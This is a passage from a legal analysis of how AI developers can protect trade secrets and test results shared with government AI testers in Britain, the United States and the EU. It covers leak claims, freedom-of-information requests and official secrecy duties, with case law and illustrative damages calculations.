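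But reciprocity does not help a developer that was careless with its secrets. Seyfarth's *Protected Status Of Trade Secrets May Be Lost By Not Insisting On Confidentiality* (2013) describes an Israeli scientist who had shown aerospace inventions to the US government and others, sometimes without an NDA. A court dismissed his claim because he had not insisted on confidentiality.

### Compensation for a taking

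The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered pesticide data that had cost Monsanto more than $23.6 million to develop. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to publish some of the data and use some to evaluate competitors' applications. The result depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each piece of data.

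| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide statute said | Could there be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could use or disclose such data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, which the agency then had to protect | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could use or disclose the data within published limits | No, if the agency kept to those limits |

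Monsanto could not rely on the Trade Secrets Act for the earliest period, because the Act punishes officials for unauthorised disclosure but does not guarantee that the government will never authorise disclosure. The company also could not get an injunction, because it could sue for compensation afterwards and the justices thought that was enough.

For an AI developer, a signed promise from CAISI would play the same role as the 1972 statute, but a press release about the importance of confidentiality probably would not. A taking has to result from authorised government action, so a takings claim fits a deliberate decision to share the training report better than a stolen file or a misdirected email.

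A pending drug case could limit such claims further. The drug company Vanda alleged that the FDA had given its secrets to makers of generic versions of its drugs. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2024) called this a new question, regardless of whether the disclosure was intentional or inadvertent. It dismissed the claim that the FDA had broken an implied contract but let the takings claim continue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the court ruled for the government in January 2025. The FDA had proposed some of the information, which specified how fast a pill dissolves, and the government could not take what its own agency had generated. Vanda had disclosed the rest in a patent application. Vanda's appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

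If the ruling stands, a developer will struggle to claim compensation for transcripts, scores and attack methods that CAISI produced, even though they may reveal as much about the model as anything the developer sent. An NDA that treats these results as the developer's confidential information would support a contract claim instead.

### Stopping an American disclosure

A developer that learns of a planned disclosure can ask a federal district court to block it as unlawful agency action, and can get a temporary order within days if the harm is imminent. The government may respond that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally can't grant an injunction in contract cases. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a company that had worked on navigation equipment for the Coast Guard sued to stop the agency from releasing technical data. The appeals court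 let the case stay in district court because the company relied on the Trade Secrets Act and its own property rights, even though the dispute also involved contracts. A developer should likewise base its request for an injunction on the Act and its property rights, and leave the NDA for a later damages claim.

### Suing the European Union

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to make good any damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. Only the EU's own courts in Luxembourg can hear the claim, starting with the General Court. The claimant's nationality doesn't matter. Under *Briantex and Di Domenico v Commission* (1989), the claimant must show an unlawful act, real damage, and a causal link between them.

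The breach usually has to be "sufficiently serious". In the European Court of First Instance's *Detlef Nölle v Council of the European Union and Commission* (1995), an importer got no compensation even though the anti-dumping duty it had challenged was invalid. But where officials have little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough, and they have less discretion when they have a duty to keep a trade secret than when they decide trade policy. The time limit is five years. According to a judgment reproduced by Nordic Procurement Enforcement, it does not start until the damage has occurred, which helps a developer whose report reaches a rival long after the leak.

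The leading case on careless disclosure began in February 1973, when Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Roche, wrote to the European Commission about price-fixing in vitamins and asked officials not to reveal his name. *The Price of Whistle blowing* (Fabri, 2012) describes what followed. In October 1974 the Commission gave Roche copies of documents that let the company work out who had supplied them. When Roche's lawyer warned that the Swiss authorities might prosecute the informant, nobody at the Commission told Adams. He was arrested when he visited Switzerland, and a Swiss court later convicted him of industrial espionage. His wife killed herself while he was in custody.

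In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable, rejecting its argument that it owed Adams no duty of confidence. The Court faulted the Commission for handling the documents carelessly and for failing to warn him. But it halved his damages because he had not told officials that the papers could identify him, had not kept in touch, and had gone back to Switzerland. Fabri thinks this was badly wrong, since an informant has no right to follow a secret investigation and has good reason to keep quiet. The criticism is persuasive, but a developer should still plan for a court to reduce its damages if it does too little to protect itself. It should tell the AI Office in writing which details are most sensitive, and keep asking who has them.

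Adams also shows how long payment can take. The Commission made a voluntary payment of £25,000 in 1980, according to Hansard (1984). The judges then gave both sides nine months to agree on damages, and Hansard (1986) records that the Commission was still studying Adams's figures seven months later. Fabri quotes an account that puts the eventual sum at £200,000, about 40% of his total costs.

### The right to object before disclosure

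A developer has a better remedy if the AI Office tells it about a disclosure in advance. The rule on advance notice comes from a dispute between AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, and ECS, a small British competitor that had complained to the Commission about AKZO's prices. AKZO had marked some of its papers as confidential, but Quimbee's *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission* recounts that the Commission sent some of them to ECS and told AKZO four days later.

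In 1986, after ECS had already received AKZO's papers, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to disclose them. The Court held that the Commission may decide whether a document contains business secrets, but that before disclosing anything it must hear the company's objections, give a reasoned decision, and then leave the company time to go to court.

The European Court of Justice (1994) extended similar protection to documents that the Commission wants to pass to national governments. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, did not want the Dutch authorities to see its contract for Norwegian gas, because the Dutch state had an interest in a rival supplier. SEP lost its appeal, but the judges accepted that a duty of secrecy might not be enough in such a case, since officials can't forget what they have read. A company that raises this concern must be able to go to court before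 the Commission passes the document on. An American developer could make the same argument if the AI Office proposed to share the developer's training report with a government that was financing a national AI company.

The developer would also need an emergency order, because filing a case does not stop the disclosure. The president of the General Court can suspend a decision if the claim looks arguable, the harm would be serious and irreparable, and the balance of interests favours waiting. Financial loss usually does not count as irreparable. But in *Commission v Pilkington* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld an order that had stopped the Commission from publishing a glassmaker's alleged business secrets, partly because nobody could have calculated the loss afterwards. Under the Commission's AI rules, the developer may have only a week to file, so its lawyers should draft the application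 before the notice arrives.

### How the three systems compare

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a claim after the event | Over four years from interview to final judgment in *Ingenious Media* | Over four years from posting to permission to proceed in *Jerome Stevens* | About two years from claim to judgment in *Adams*, before any agreement on the sum |
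| Emergency order against the tester | In judicial review, but not in an ordinary civil claim | In district court, if the claim does not depend on a contract | From the president of the General Court |
| Evidence about the leak | Disclosure of documents, including by some outsiders | Broad exchange of documents, and questioning of officials under oath | Limited, but courts may hold missing evidence against the institution |
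| National-security secrecy | Closed hearings | State secrets privilege, which can end the case | Judges may see material that the claimant can't |
| Measure of loss | Actual loss, the wrongdoer's profit or a notional licence fee | Varies with the type of claim | Actual and certain loss |

Proving who leaked the report may be harder than proving that the leak was unlawful. A developer in any of these courts has to show that the tester was probably the source, and its case will be weaker if many of its own employees had access to the report. This problem did not arise in Jerome Stevens and Adams because the disclosures were easy to trace to the agency.

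English courts can order a person who was mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, to name the wrongdoer. The developer could use such an order to find out from the competitor where its copy came from. But since 2013 a statute has prevented these orders from revealing information from the intelligence services, which would matter if AISI had shared the report with GCHQ. If the competitor is in the United States, an American federal court can order it to provide evidence for use in the London case.

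The EU courts have less power to obtain evidence, but they have sometimes compensated for that. In *Franchet and Byk v Commission* (2008), two senior officials at the EU's statistics agency complained that the press had learned of a fraud inquiry into them. The judges said that if a leak could have had several causes, and the institution best placed to identify the real one offered no evidence, the uncertainty should count against that institution. They awarded the officials €56,000. An AI developer could use that reasoning if the AI Office had kept no record of who opened its report.

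National-security secrecy is likely to do the most damage to a developer's claim in the United States. The government can refuse to produce evidence that would reveal state secrets, and in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because judges could not resolve the claim without such evidence. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a claim over a leak from one of those tests might never get a full trial. In Britain, the judge can hold a closed hearing, in which a security-cleared lawyer represents the developer's interests but can't freely discuss the secret evidence with the developer. Although this restriction is a drawback for the developer, a closed hearing is usually better than having no hearing.

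The developer also has secrets to protect in court. In *Varec SA v Belgian State* (2008), a case about a contract for tank parts, the European Court of Justice held that a body reviewing a public contract must be able to withhold one bidder's business secrets from another. British and American judges can also restrict who sees such evidence.

These rules largely support the parity view on access to courts, but less so on timing. A foreign developer can get a hearing in all three systems, but an emergency order is useful only if someone warns the developer before the disclosure. The Commission must give warning before releasing disputed documents in a formal case, while AISI and CAISI may have no such duty unless the developer has negotiated one.

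### The training report in each court

Suppose an AISI official emails a US developer's training report to the wrong address and it reaches a competitor. If there is an NDA, the developer sues DSIT in the High Court for breach of contract, and adds a claim for breach of confidence in case the NDA doesn't cover the leak. On the same day, it asks for an injunction against the competitor. Delay in the case against DSIT would then do little further harm, because an order against DSIT would no longer keep the report from the competitor. The judge may require an overseas claimant to put up money for the government's legal costs, which is a nuisance for a large developer and could be a serious problem for a small one.

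If CAISI accidentally posts a London developer's report on its website, the facts would be close to those of *Jerome Stevens*. Without an NDA, the developer would have to submit a claim to the agency before suing under the FTCA, and would have to overcome the exclusion for injuries suffered abroad. With an NDA, it would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where it should satisfy the reciprocity rule under *O'Keefe*. The NDA helps this developer even more than it would help an American one, because it avoids the argument about where the injury happened.

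The AI Office might instead propose to show the report to a rival that is defending itself in a formal case. The developer should object, ask for a reasoned decision, and apply to the General Court before the week ends. If an official leaks the report, the developer can only claim damages under Article 340 and will have to prove its loss in some detail.

A judgment from the tester's own courts should be easier to collect than one from the developer's home courts. A British department must pay a judgment against it, and the US Treasury has a standing fund for most judgments against the federal government. The EU pays from its budget.

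### Putting a price on the leak

English judges have long tried to value secrets by asking what a buyer would have paid. In *Seager v Copydex (No 2)* (1969), a case about a carpet grip, Lord Denning distinguished between information that any competent consultant could have supplied, which is worth a consultant's fee, and inventive information, which might be worth the equivalent of years of royalties. DSIT would argue that the competitor could have learned most of the training method by hiring an experienced researcher, while the developer would argue that no such researcher was available to hire.

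The following calculation assumes the developer wins that argument. Its figures are all invented to illustrate the method.

| Step | Assumed or calculated figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the experiments that the report lets the competitor skip | $80 million (assumed) |
| Chance that the competitor would otherwise have had to run them | 60% (assumed) |
| Expected saving | $80 million × 60% = $48 million |
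| Share of the saving that the developer would have charged for a licence | 50% (assumed) |
| Notional licence fee | $48 million × 50% = $24 million |

The developer might prefer to claim its own lost profit. If its technical lead was worth $20 million a month, the leak shortened that lead by five months, and the competitor had a 50% chance of catching up anyway, the loss would be $20 million × 5 × 50%, or $50 million. These figures are also assumptions, and a court would probably find them harder to accept for an unreleased model.

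The 60% in the table reduces the award because an English court can discount damages for uncertainty about what a competitor might have done. But the developer must show that AISI was more likely than not the source of the leak. If it shows only a 40% probability, it gets nothing rather than 40% of $24 million. If it shows 60%, it can recover the full $24 million.

The developer would also have to consider that risk before suing. If it assumes that it has a 35% chance of winning $24 million and that it will spend $4 million on legal costs it won't recover, the expected value of the case is $24 million × 35% − $4 million, or $4.4 million. That is less than a tenth of the $50 million it thinks it lost. Real results can be worse, as in US Marine's case, where the company was awarded just over 2% of what it had asked for and then lost that on appeal.

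The developer's own conduct can reduce the damages further. If the AI Office had leaked the report and the General Court valued the loss at $24 million, a developer that had never said which pages were sensitive might receive only half, as Adams did.

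## What freedom-of-information laws can expose

A competitor, like a journalist, can use freedom-of-information laws to request a government tester's report on an unreleased model. In Britain, the United States and the EU, the competitor probably won't get the developer's technical secrets if officials handle the request properly. It is more likely to learn that the test took place, its terms and how the model performed. The exemptions that protect companies' secrets are strongest for material that companies supply, but a tester writes much of its file itself.

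Suppose a tester has written an evaluation report on a US developer's model. It quotes the developer's training report and adds the tester's own scores, transcripts and a description of an attack that got past the model's safeguards. A competitor asks for the whole evaluation report and for the agreement under which the test took place.

### A request to AISI

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to every British government department. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, so anyone can request its records from DSIT. This could change under a promised law to underpin the institute's powers, which Hersey (2024) mentioned in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. If that law made the institute a separate body, Parliament could leave it outside the Act, as it did with the research funding agency ARIA in 2022.

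The competitor can be based anywhere and does not have to give a reason. DSIT normally has 20 working days to answer, but can take longer to weigh the public interest. It may refuse if finding the material would cost more than £600, equivalent to 24 hours of work under the rules. DSIT might be able to use that limit to refuse a request for every transcript AISI has saved, but not a request for one report.

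The Act covers only information that DSIT holds. If officials read the training report on the developer's own system and kept no copy, DSIT probably does not hold it, although it does hold any notes they took. This is a good reason to follow the practical view and limit access.

Four exemptions matter most.

| Exemption | What it protects | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| Section 41, confidential information | Information DSIT obtained from someone else, if its release would be an actionable breach of confidence | None under the Act, but a public-interest defence can defeat the claim for breach of confidence itself |
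| Section 43, commercial interests | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, anyone's commercial interests | Yes |
| Section 24, national security | Information that DSIT must withhold to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Section 27, international relations | Information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, relations with other states, and confidential information from other states or international organisations | Yes |

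Where the test applies, DSIT must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is the stronger of the two.

Section 41 can cover the quotations from the training report, because they came from the developer. It does not cover AISI's scores, which AISI produced itself, and it usually does not cover the testing agreement either. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a council wanted to keep its airport's deal with Ryanair secret. The Information Tribunal held that terms two parties have agreed on are not information that one obtained from the other. It accepted that release might harm commercial interests, but ordered the council to disclose the terms anyway. A secrecy clause in an NDA therefore does not determine whether the NDA itself must be disclosed. The tribunal accepted, however, that a contract might contain one side's technical information, which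 section 41 could still cover.

For the rest of the report, DSIT would need other exemptions. Section 24 is well suited to withholding a working attack on a safeguard, but poorly suited to withholding a mediocre score. A minister can sign a certificate that makes it hard to dispute that the section 24 exemption applies. If AISI plans to publish its findings, DSIT could also use section 22A, which protects continuing research from premature release and is also subject to a public-interest test. Anything GCHQ supplied is absolutely exempt under section 23.

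Section 27 is mainly useful for withholding material that CAISI has shared in confidence, since a private developer is not a state. But DSIT could plausibly argue that publishing AISI's findings about an American model would damage relations with Washington, given the White House's brief attempt to review such models first.

### What requesters have obtained

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) does not appear to have published a response to any request for AISI's testing agreements, a list of tested models or unpublished results. It did answer a request about a conference that AISI was planning in San Francisco. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week and explained how officials chose the guests, but withheld the guests' names as personal data.

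Officials have volunteered some information about testing. According to Hersey, they said in November 2024 that AISI had tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI. In January 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan declined to say which developers' latest models AISI had seen, but said it aims to publish results where it can, according to Parallel Parliament.

Statements like these can make it harder to refuse a later request. In 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in research tax relief claims, asked HMRC whether the team handling those claims used tools such as ChatGPT. HMRC confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it. After Elsbury complained, HMRC said it should have refused to confirm or deny holding any. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that the tribunal thought it was too late for HMRC to take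 that position, and found no evidence that confirmation would help fraudsters. DSIT would have a similar problem if it refused to say whether AISI had tested a model after a minister had already named it. But HMRC could still claim another exemption to withhold the records, so Elsbury had not yet won the right to see them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on complaints about refused requests, has recently sided with departments in two comparable cases. The ICO's December decision, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), concerned a request about ministerial meetings with Amazon over its £8 billion investment in cloud computing. DSIT had released some information and withheld the rest under section 43 and section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs, and the ICO allowed this. DSIT could presumably make the same argument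 about meetings with OpenAI, though the public may have a stronger claim to know about dangerous capabilities found in safety tests than about an investment negotiation.

A requester can get more information even when their complaint fails. In a companion case, the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026), the Treasury released more material about the same investment when it reviewed its own refusal, and more again during the Commissioner's investigation. A developer that stops following a request after the original refusal may therefore miss a later release.

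The second case, from June 2026, concerned a request for the evaluation of pilots in which the Home Office tried AI tools on asylum applications. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Commissioner upheld the refusal under section 41 and under section 35, which protects policy that officials are still developing. Some of the evaluation must have come from outside the Home Office, because section 41 could not have applied otherwise. AISI would find section 35 harder to use, because most of its reports concern a company's product rather than a policy that ministers are considering.

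The Home Office had already published a summary of what were probably the same pilots. One tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN, an immigration news service. A developer can similarly expect AISI to publish headline findings and withhold the underlying evaluation.

The Commissioner does not accept every claim of confidence. In October 2025, the Commissioner rejected the Home Office's section 41 claim over information about asylum seekers who had died, and ordered the department to disclose it (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2025). That decision is under appeal. The case did not involve trade secrets, but it shows that officials must prove the exemption applies.

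### Whether test transcripts are public records

The Act covers information "recorded in any form", which includes saved transcripts. Under the Information Commissioner's 2026 guidance, it also covers AI outputs that public bodies hold. DSIT had accepted this in practice by March 2025, when New Scientist reported obtaining the ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had held in his official role.

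It is harder to say whether section 41 protects a transcript. AISI wrote the prompts, and the developer's model generated the answers. If AISI used an API, the developer can argue that AISI obtained the answers from the developer, whose servers sent them. If AISI ran the weights on government computers, it seems to have produced the whole transcript itself. No tribunal appears to have decided the point. It would be odd for the answer to depend on whose computer ran the model, and a tribunal might instead ask whether the transcript reveals something the developer supplied in confidence.

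A transcript is also usually more valuable before the model's release, when it may show abilities that competitors do not know about. Once the model is on sale, anyone can get similar answers by asking similar questions, so the claim to confidentiality is weak. The main exceptions are transcripts from a version without safeguards and raw reasoning that customers never see. A large enough collection of that reasoning could help a competitor train an imitation of the model, so DSIT should be able to explain the commercial harm under section 43.

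### A request to CAISI

The US Freedom of Information Act covers CAISI through the Commerce Department. The Act's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, which includes a foreign company.

The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to satisfy in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and the newspaper won at trial because the evidence of harm was weak. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under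 an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so a developer should get one in writing from CAISI.

The training report easily meets this test. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must also foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record. Judges disagree about how much this requirement adds to Exemption 4, but it should make little difference for an unpublished training method.

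CAISI's own findings are more exposed to disclosure, for much the same reason as AISI's. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), journalists wanted records of emergency loans to banks. The appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 did not apply, because the Federal Reserve banks had generated the information about the loans rather than obtaining it from the borrowers. A score that CAISI calculated seems similar, since CAISI generated it.

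A case about the Boeing 737 MAX is better for developers. After two fatal crashes, a passengers' group asked the Federal Aviation Administration for the documents behind its decision to let the aircraft fly again. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold Boeing's technical submissions, as well as its own comments where they would reveal what Boeing had submitted. Officials and Boeing had publicly promised transparency, but the court thought those general promises did not end the confidentiality of particular documents.

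CAISI could therefore withhold a page explaining how the developer's training method produced a dangerous ability. It would have more trouble withholding the finding itself, that the model has that ability. It might then invoke Exemption 5, which covers drafts and internal advice, or Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information and is realistic for a test in a classified setting.

A move to the White House could take some records outside the Act. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover the president's immediate personal staff, or units whose sole function is to advise and assist the president. The move might therefore make a developer's documents harder for requesters to obtain while increasing the risk of political use.

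### Suing to stop an American release

When an American agency may have to release a company's confidential commercial information, *Executive Order 12600* (1987) usually requires it to notify the company first, allow a reasonable time for objections, and explain its reasons in writing before overruling them.

The company can then bring a reverse Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) suit, which asks a court to block the release. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing reports on the employment of women and minorities at its plants. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, so Chrysler could not base its suit on that Act. But Chrysler could ask a judge to set aside the release as contrary to law, including on the ground that it violated the Trade Secrets Act.

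The D.C. Circuit strengthened the argument in *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), holding that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. If the training report qualifies for the exemption, CAISI generally has no discretion to release it. Companies have won such cases, including one in 1999 in which the same court stopped NASA from releasing the detailed prices that McDonnell Douglas charged for launching satellites.

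Judges normally decide such a case on the documents the agency had when it made its decision. A developer that sends the agency a two-line objection and saves its evidence for trial may therefore lose. The objection to the agency should go through the evaluation report passage by passage and explain what a competitor could learn from each.

A company can also take part when someone else sues for its information. The Agriculture Department lost to the *Argus Leader* and decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, joined the case and took it to the Supreme Court.

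This protection is less reliable once one government shares the information with another. If AISI passes a developer's report to CAISI and a competitor then requests it from CAISI, American officials may warn AISI rather than the developer. Government rules often treat a company that supplied information indirectly as a submitter, but officials can only warn a company they know about. The developer should therefore put its name and contact details on every confidential page.

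### The fight over the White House framework

The most prominent request about American model testing concerns the rules for testing. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, the companies involved and the framework's legal authority. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry deal with software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for evaluation reports, and it did not send the request to CAISI or NIST.

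*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) states that neither the Treasury nor the export-control bureau had acknowledged the request by 1 September. The science office had said it could not accept requests sent as attachments, and asked for the text in the body of an email. Protect Democracy sued that day (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*) and asked the federal court in Washington to order expedited disclosure (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*).

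The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) explains. There were 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself runs to seven pages. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity statute and the exemption for internal advice.
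- A seven-page draft executive order discusses legal authority. The government relied only on the exemption for internal advice.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. Besides national security and the cybersecurity statute, the government cited Exemption 4, because it had derived the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

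The last group should reassure developers somewhat. Officials treated a customer list as a company's secret, even in messages the government had written. That resembles the reasoning in *Flyers Rights*, and CAISI could use it to withhold parts of an evaluation report.

The national security argument for withholding the framework may be weaker. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and El-Mallawany said that the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. An agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, but must follow stricter procedures. The court may therefore want to know when officials classified the framework and who approved it. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

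The outcome also matters to developers that work with foreign testers. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. An American developer outside the framework can't read the rule that might forbid it from giving AISI access.

### A request to the AI Office

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people or companies based in a member state, a right to documents that the European Commission has drawn up or received, including those of the AI Office. An American competitor based outside the EU has no such right itself, but it can request documents through a European subsidiary or a law firm. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that once.

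The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, and no public interest can outweigh those grounds. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires release. Unlike Exemption 4, the protection for commercial interests does not depend on who wrote the document. It can therefore cover an AI Office report full of the office's own findings if disclosure would do enough harm.

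PTC Therapeutics, an American drug company, failed to prove that releasing its data would harm it. PTC had given the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a clinical study report on Translarna, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2015 another drug company asked for the report. EMA proposed to release it with a few passages blacked out, and PTC sued, arguing that the whole report was commercially confidential.

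In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), PTC argued that such reports should be presumed confidential, so that it would not have to defend each passage. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that an institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality where the law supports one, but does not have to. PTC had to identify particular passages and explain how releasing them would actually harm it. The Court found the risk that a competitor might benefit too hypothetical. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, would have presumed the reports confidential.

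The case counts against the parity view's claim that regulators keep companies' secrets, since EMA itself wanted to release the report. But EMA did agree to black out some details, and the president of the General Court suspended the release of the rest while the case went on, which kept it from PTC's competitor for more than four years. That delay may be too short for a drug with a long commercial life, but a training method could easily be obsolete by then, so an AI developer might be satisfied with the same delay even if it lost the case.

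The AI Office could also argue for a general presumption against disclosure, an argument that EMA lacked. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court accepted such a presumption for the files of a cartel investigation, partly because companies might otherwise stop cooperating with investigators. The Commission could claim the same for an evaluation under the AI Act, particularly while it is considering a fine. No court has decided whether the presumption applies there. If it does not, the developer will have to give specific reasons for each passage it wants to protect, which PTC did not do.

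### Who must warn the developer

The three systems differ more in what they offer the developer than in what they exempt.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An official code encourages consultation, but the Act gives no right to it | Usually required when an agency may have to release confidential commercial information | Consultation required unless it is clear whether the document should be released |
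| Objection | DSIT considers it and decides | The agency must consider it and give written reasons for overruling it | The Commission considers it and decides |
| Challenge before release | Judicial review, if the developer finds out in time | Suit in federal district court | Annulment claim in the General Court, with a request to suspend release |
| Role in a requester's case | No right of its own to appeal the Commissioner's decision, but it can ask to join a tribunal case | Can ask to join the lawsuit | Can ask to join the court case |

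Britain gives the developer the least recourse. If the Commissioner orders DSIT to release an evaluation report and DSIT decides not to appeal, the developer cannot appeal in its place, as the grocers effectively did in *Argus Leader*. The developer would have to seek judicial review, and it may have only a few weeks before DSIT must comply with the order. It also cannot sue for damages merely because DSIT misapplied the Act. It would need a claim for breach of confidence or of the NDA. A clause requiring notice of every request, complaint and appeal is therefore more important in an agreement with AISI than in one with CAISI.

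Singapore, which also has an AI safety institute, has no general freedom-of-information law. Competitors therefore cannot use such a law to request information there, but officials may still publish what they know unless something else forbids it.

### Technical secrets or the fact of testing

All three legal systems protect the training method well. Exemptions fit it closely, the harm from disclosure is easy to explain, and the tester has no obvious reason to want it published. A freedom-of-information law can override a promise of secrecy, but it is unlikely to do so for a marked technical document that the developer has never published.

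A clerical error is a more realistic danger. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a routine request with a spreadsheet whose hidden sheet listed the surnames, initials and roles of nearly 9,500 officers and staff. The spreadsheet stayed online for more than two hours. An AISI official could make a similar mistake by leaving in an annex or badly redacting a page. DSIT could not then say that the Act had required the disclosure, and the developer would have an ordinary claim for a leak.

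Testers have less reason, and often less legal ground, to hide that a test happened. Much of this testing is already public knowledge. Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026 every major frontier developer in the United States was taking part in CAISI's voluntary pre-release testing. The name of an unreleased model is more sensitive, because competitors could learn from it what is coming and roughly when. Section 43 and Exemption 4 can protect the name until the launch, but probably not for long afterwards.

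Freedom-of-information requests are more likely to expose the terms of testing than the training method, particularly in Britain after *Derry*. For most developers, disclosure of the terms would be embarrassing at worst. It could matter more if the agreement shows that one government received deeper access than another, or that the developer accepted a use of its information that it had played down in public. Technical detail should go in a separate annex that the developer supplies and marks as confidential, so that officials can release the main agreement without it.

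Disclosing test results could do the developer the most damage, and the results have the least legal protection. A finding that a model helps with biological weapons could delay a launch or frighten customers, and the developer can't easily call it a trade secret when the tester discovered it. National security may justify withholding the details, but hardly a summary score. The public also has a much stronger interest in that finding than in how the developer trained the model. A developer that wants time to fix a problem should negotiate a date for publishing the results, since DSIT can use a firm publication plan to resist a request that arrives before then.

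## Whether statutory secrecy duties make foreign access acceptable

Secrecy laws restrict what officials may disclose on their own initiative, whereas freedom-of-information laws govern what they must release on request. Secrecy laws apply even if the developer has negotiated no protections of its own, and the parity view relies heavily on them. Their protection varies by jurisdiction. The EU's duties bind the most people and cover the most information, American law has a general criminal penalty for leaks of business secrets, and AISI has no secrecy statute of its own. None of these rules compensates the developer, and all deal better with disclosure than with misuse. They are a reasonable basis for giving a foreign tester API access, but a weak one for giving it weights or a training method.

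### The duties on EU officials

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code that they obtain in carrying out their tasks. That wording probably covers an evaluator's scores and transcripts as well as the developer's documents, since the evaluator obtains both through the work. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it.

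The main exception is in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An official who exposed a developer's illegal conduct might therefore have a defence.

Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. The Commission does not have to ask the developer first or tell it afterwards. A London developer's training report could reach US regulators in this way, although no such arrangement for AI testing appears to be public.

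EU staff also have an older duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016). It forbids officials, other staff and committee members, even after they leave, from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, their business relations and their costs.

In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's Court of First Instance explained that professional secrecy covers information only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection. An unpublished training method easily meets these conditions, but a bad safety score may not, because a court could decide that a developer has no legitimate interest in hiding it.

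Article 339 forbids disclosure but does not mention misuse. The most useful precedent on misuse is a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks, *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca Privada*. The Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use as evidence information that the banks had given the Commission for a different purpose, but could consider it when deciding whether to open a case of their own. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, an official could not cite the training report in a trade dispute, but could still be influenced by it.

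### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission request source code, weights, employee-level access, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to change the model's state during a test. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

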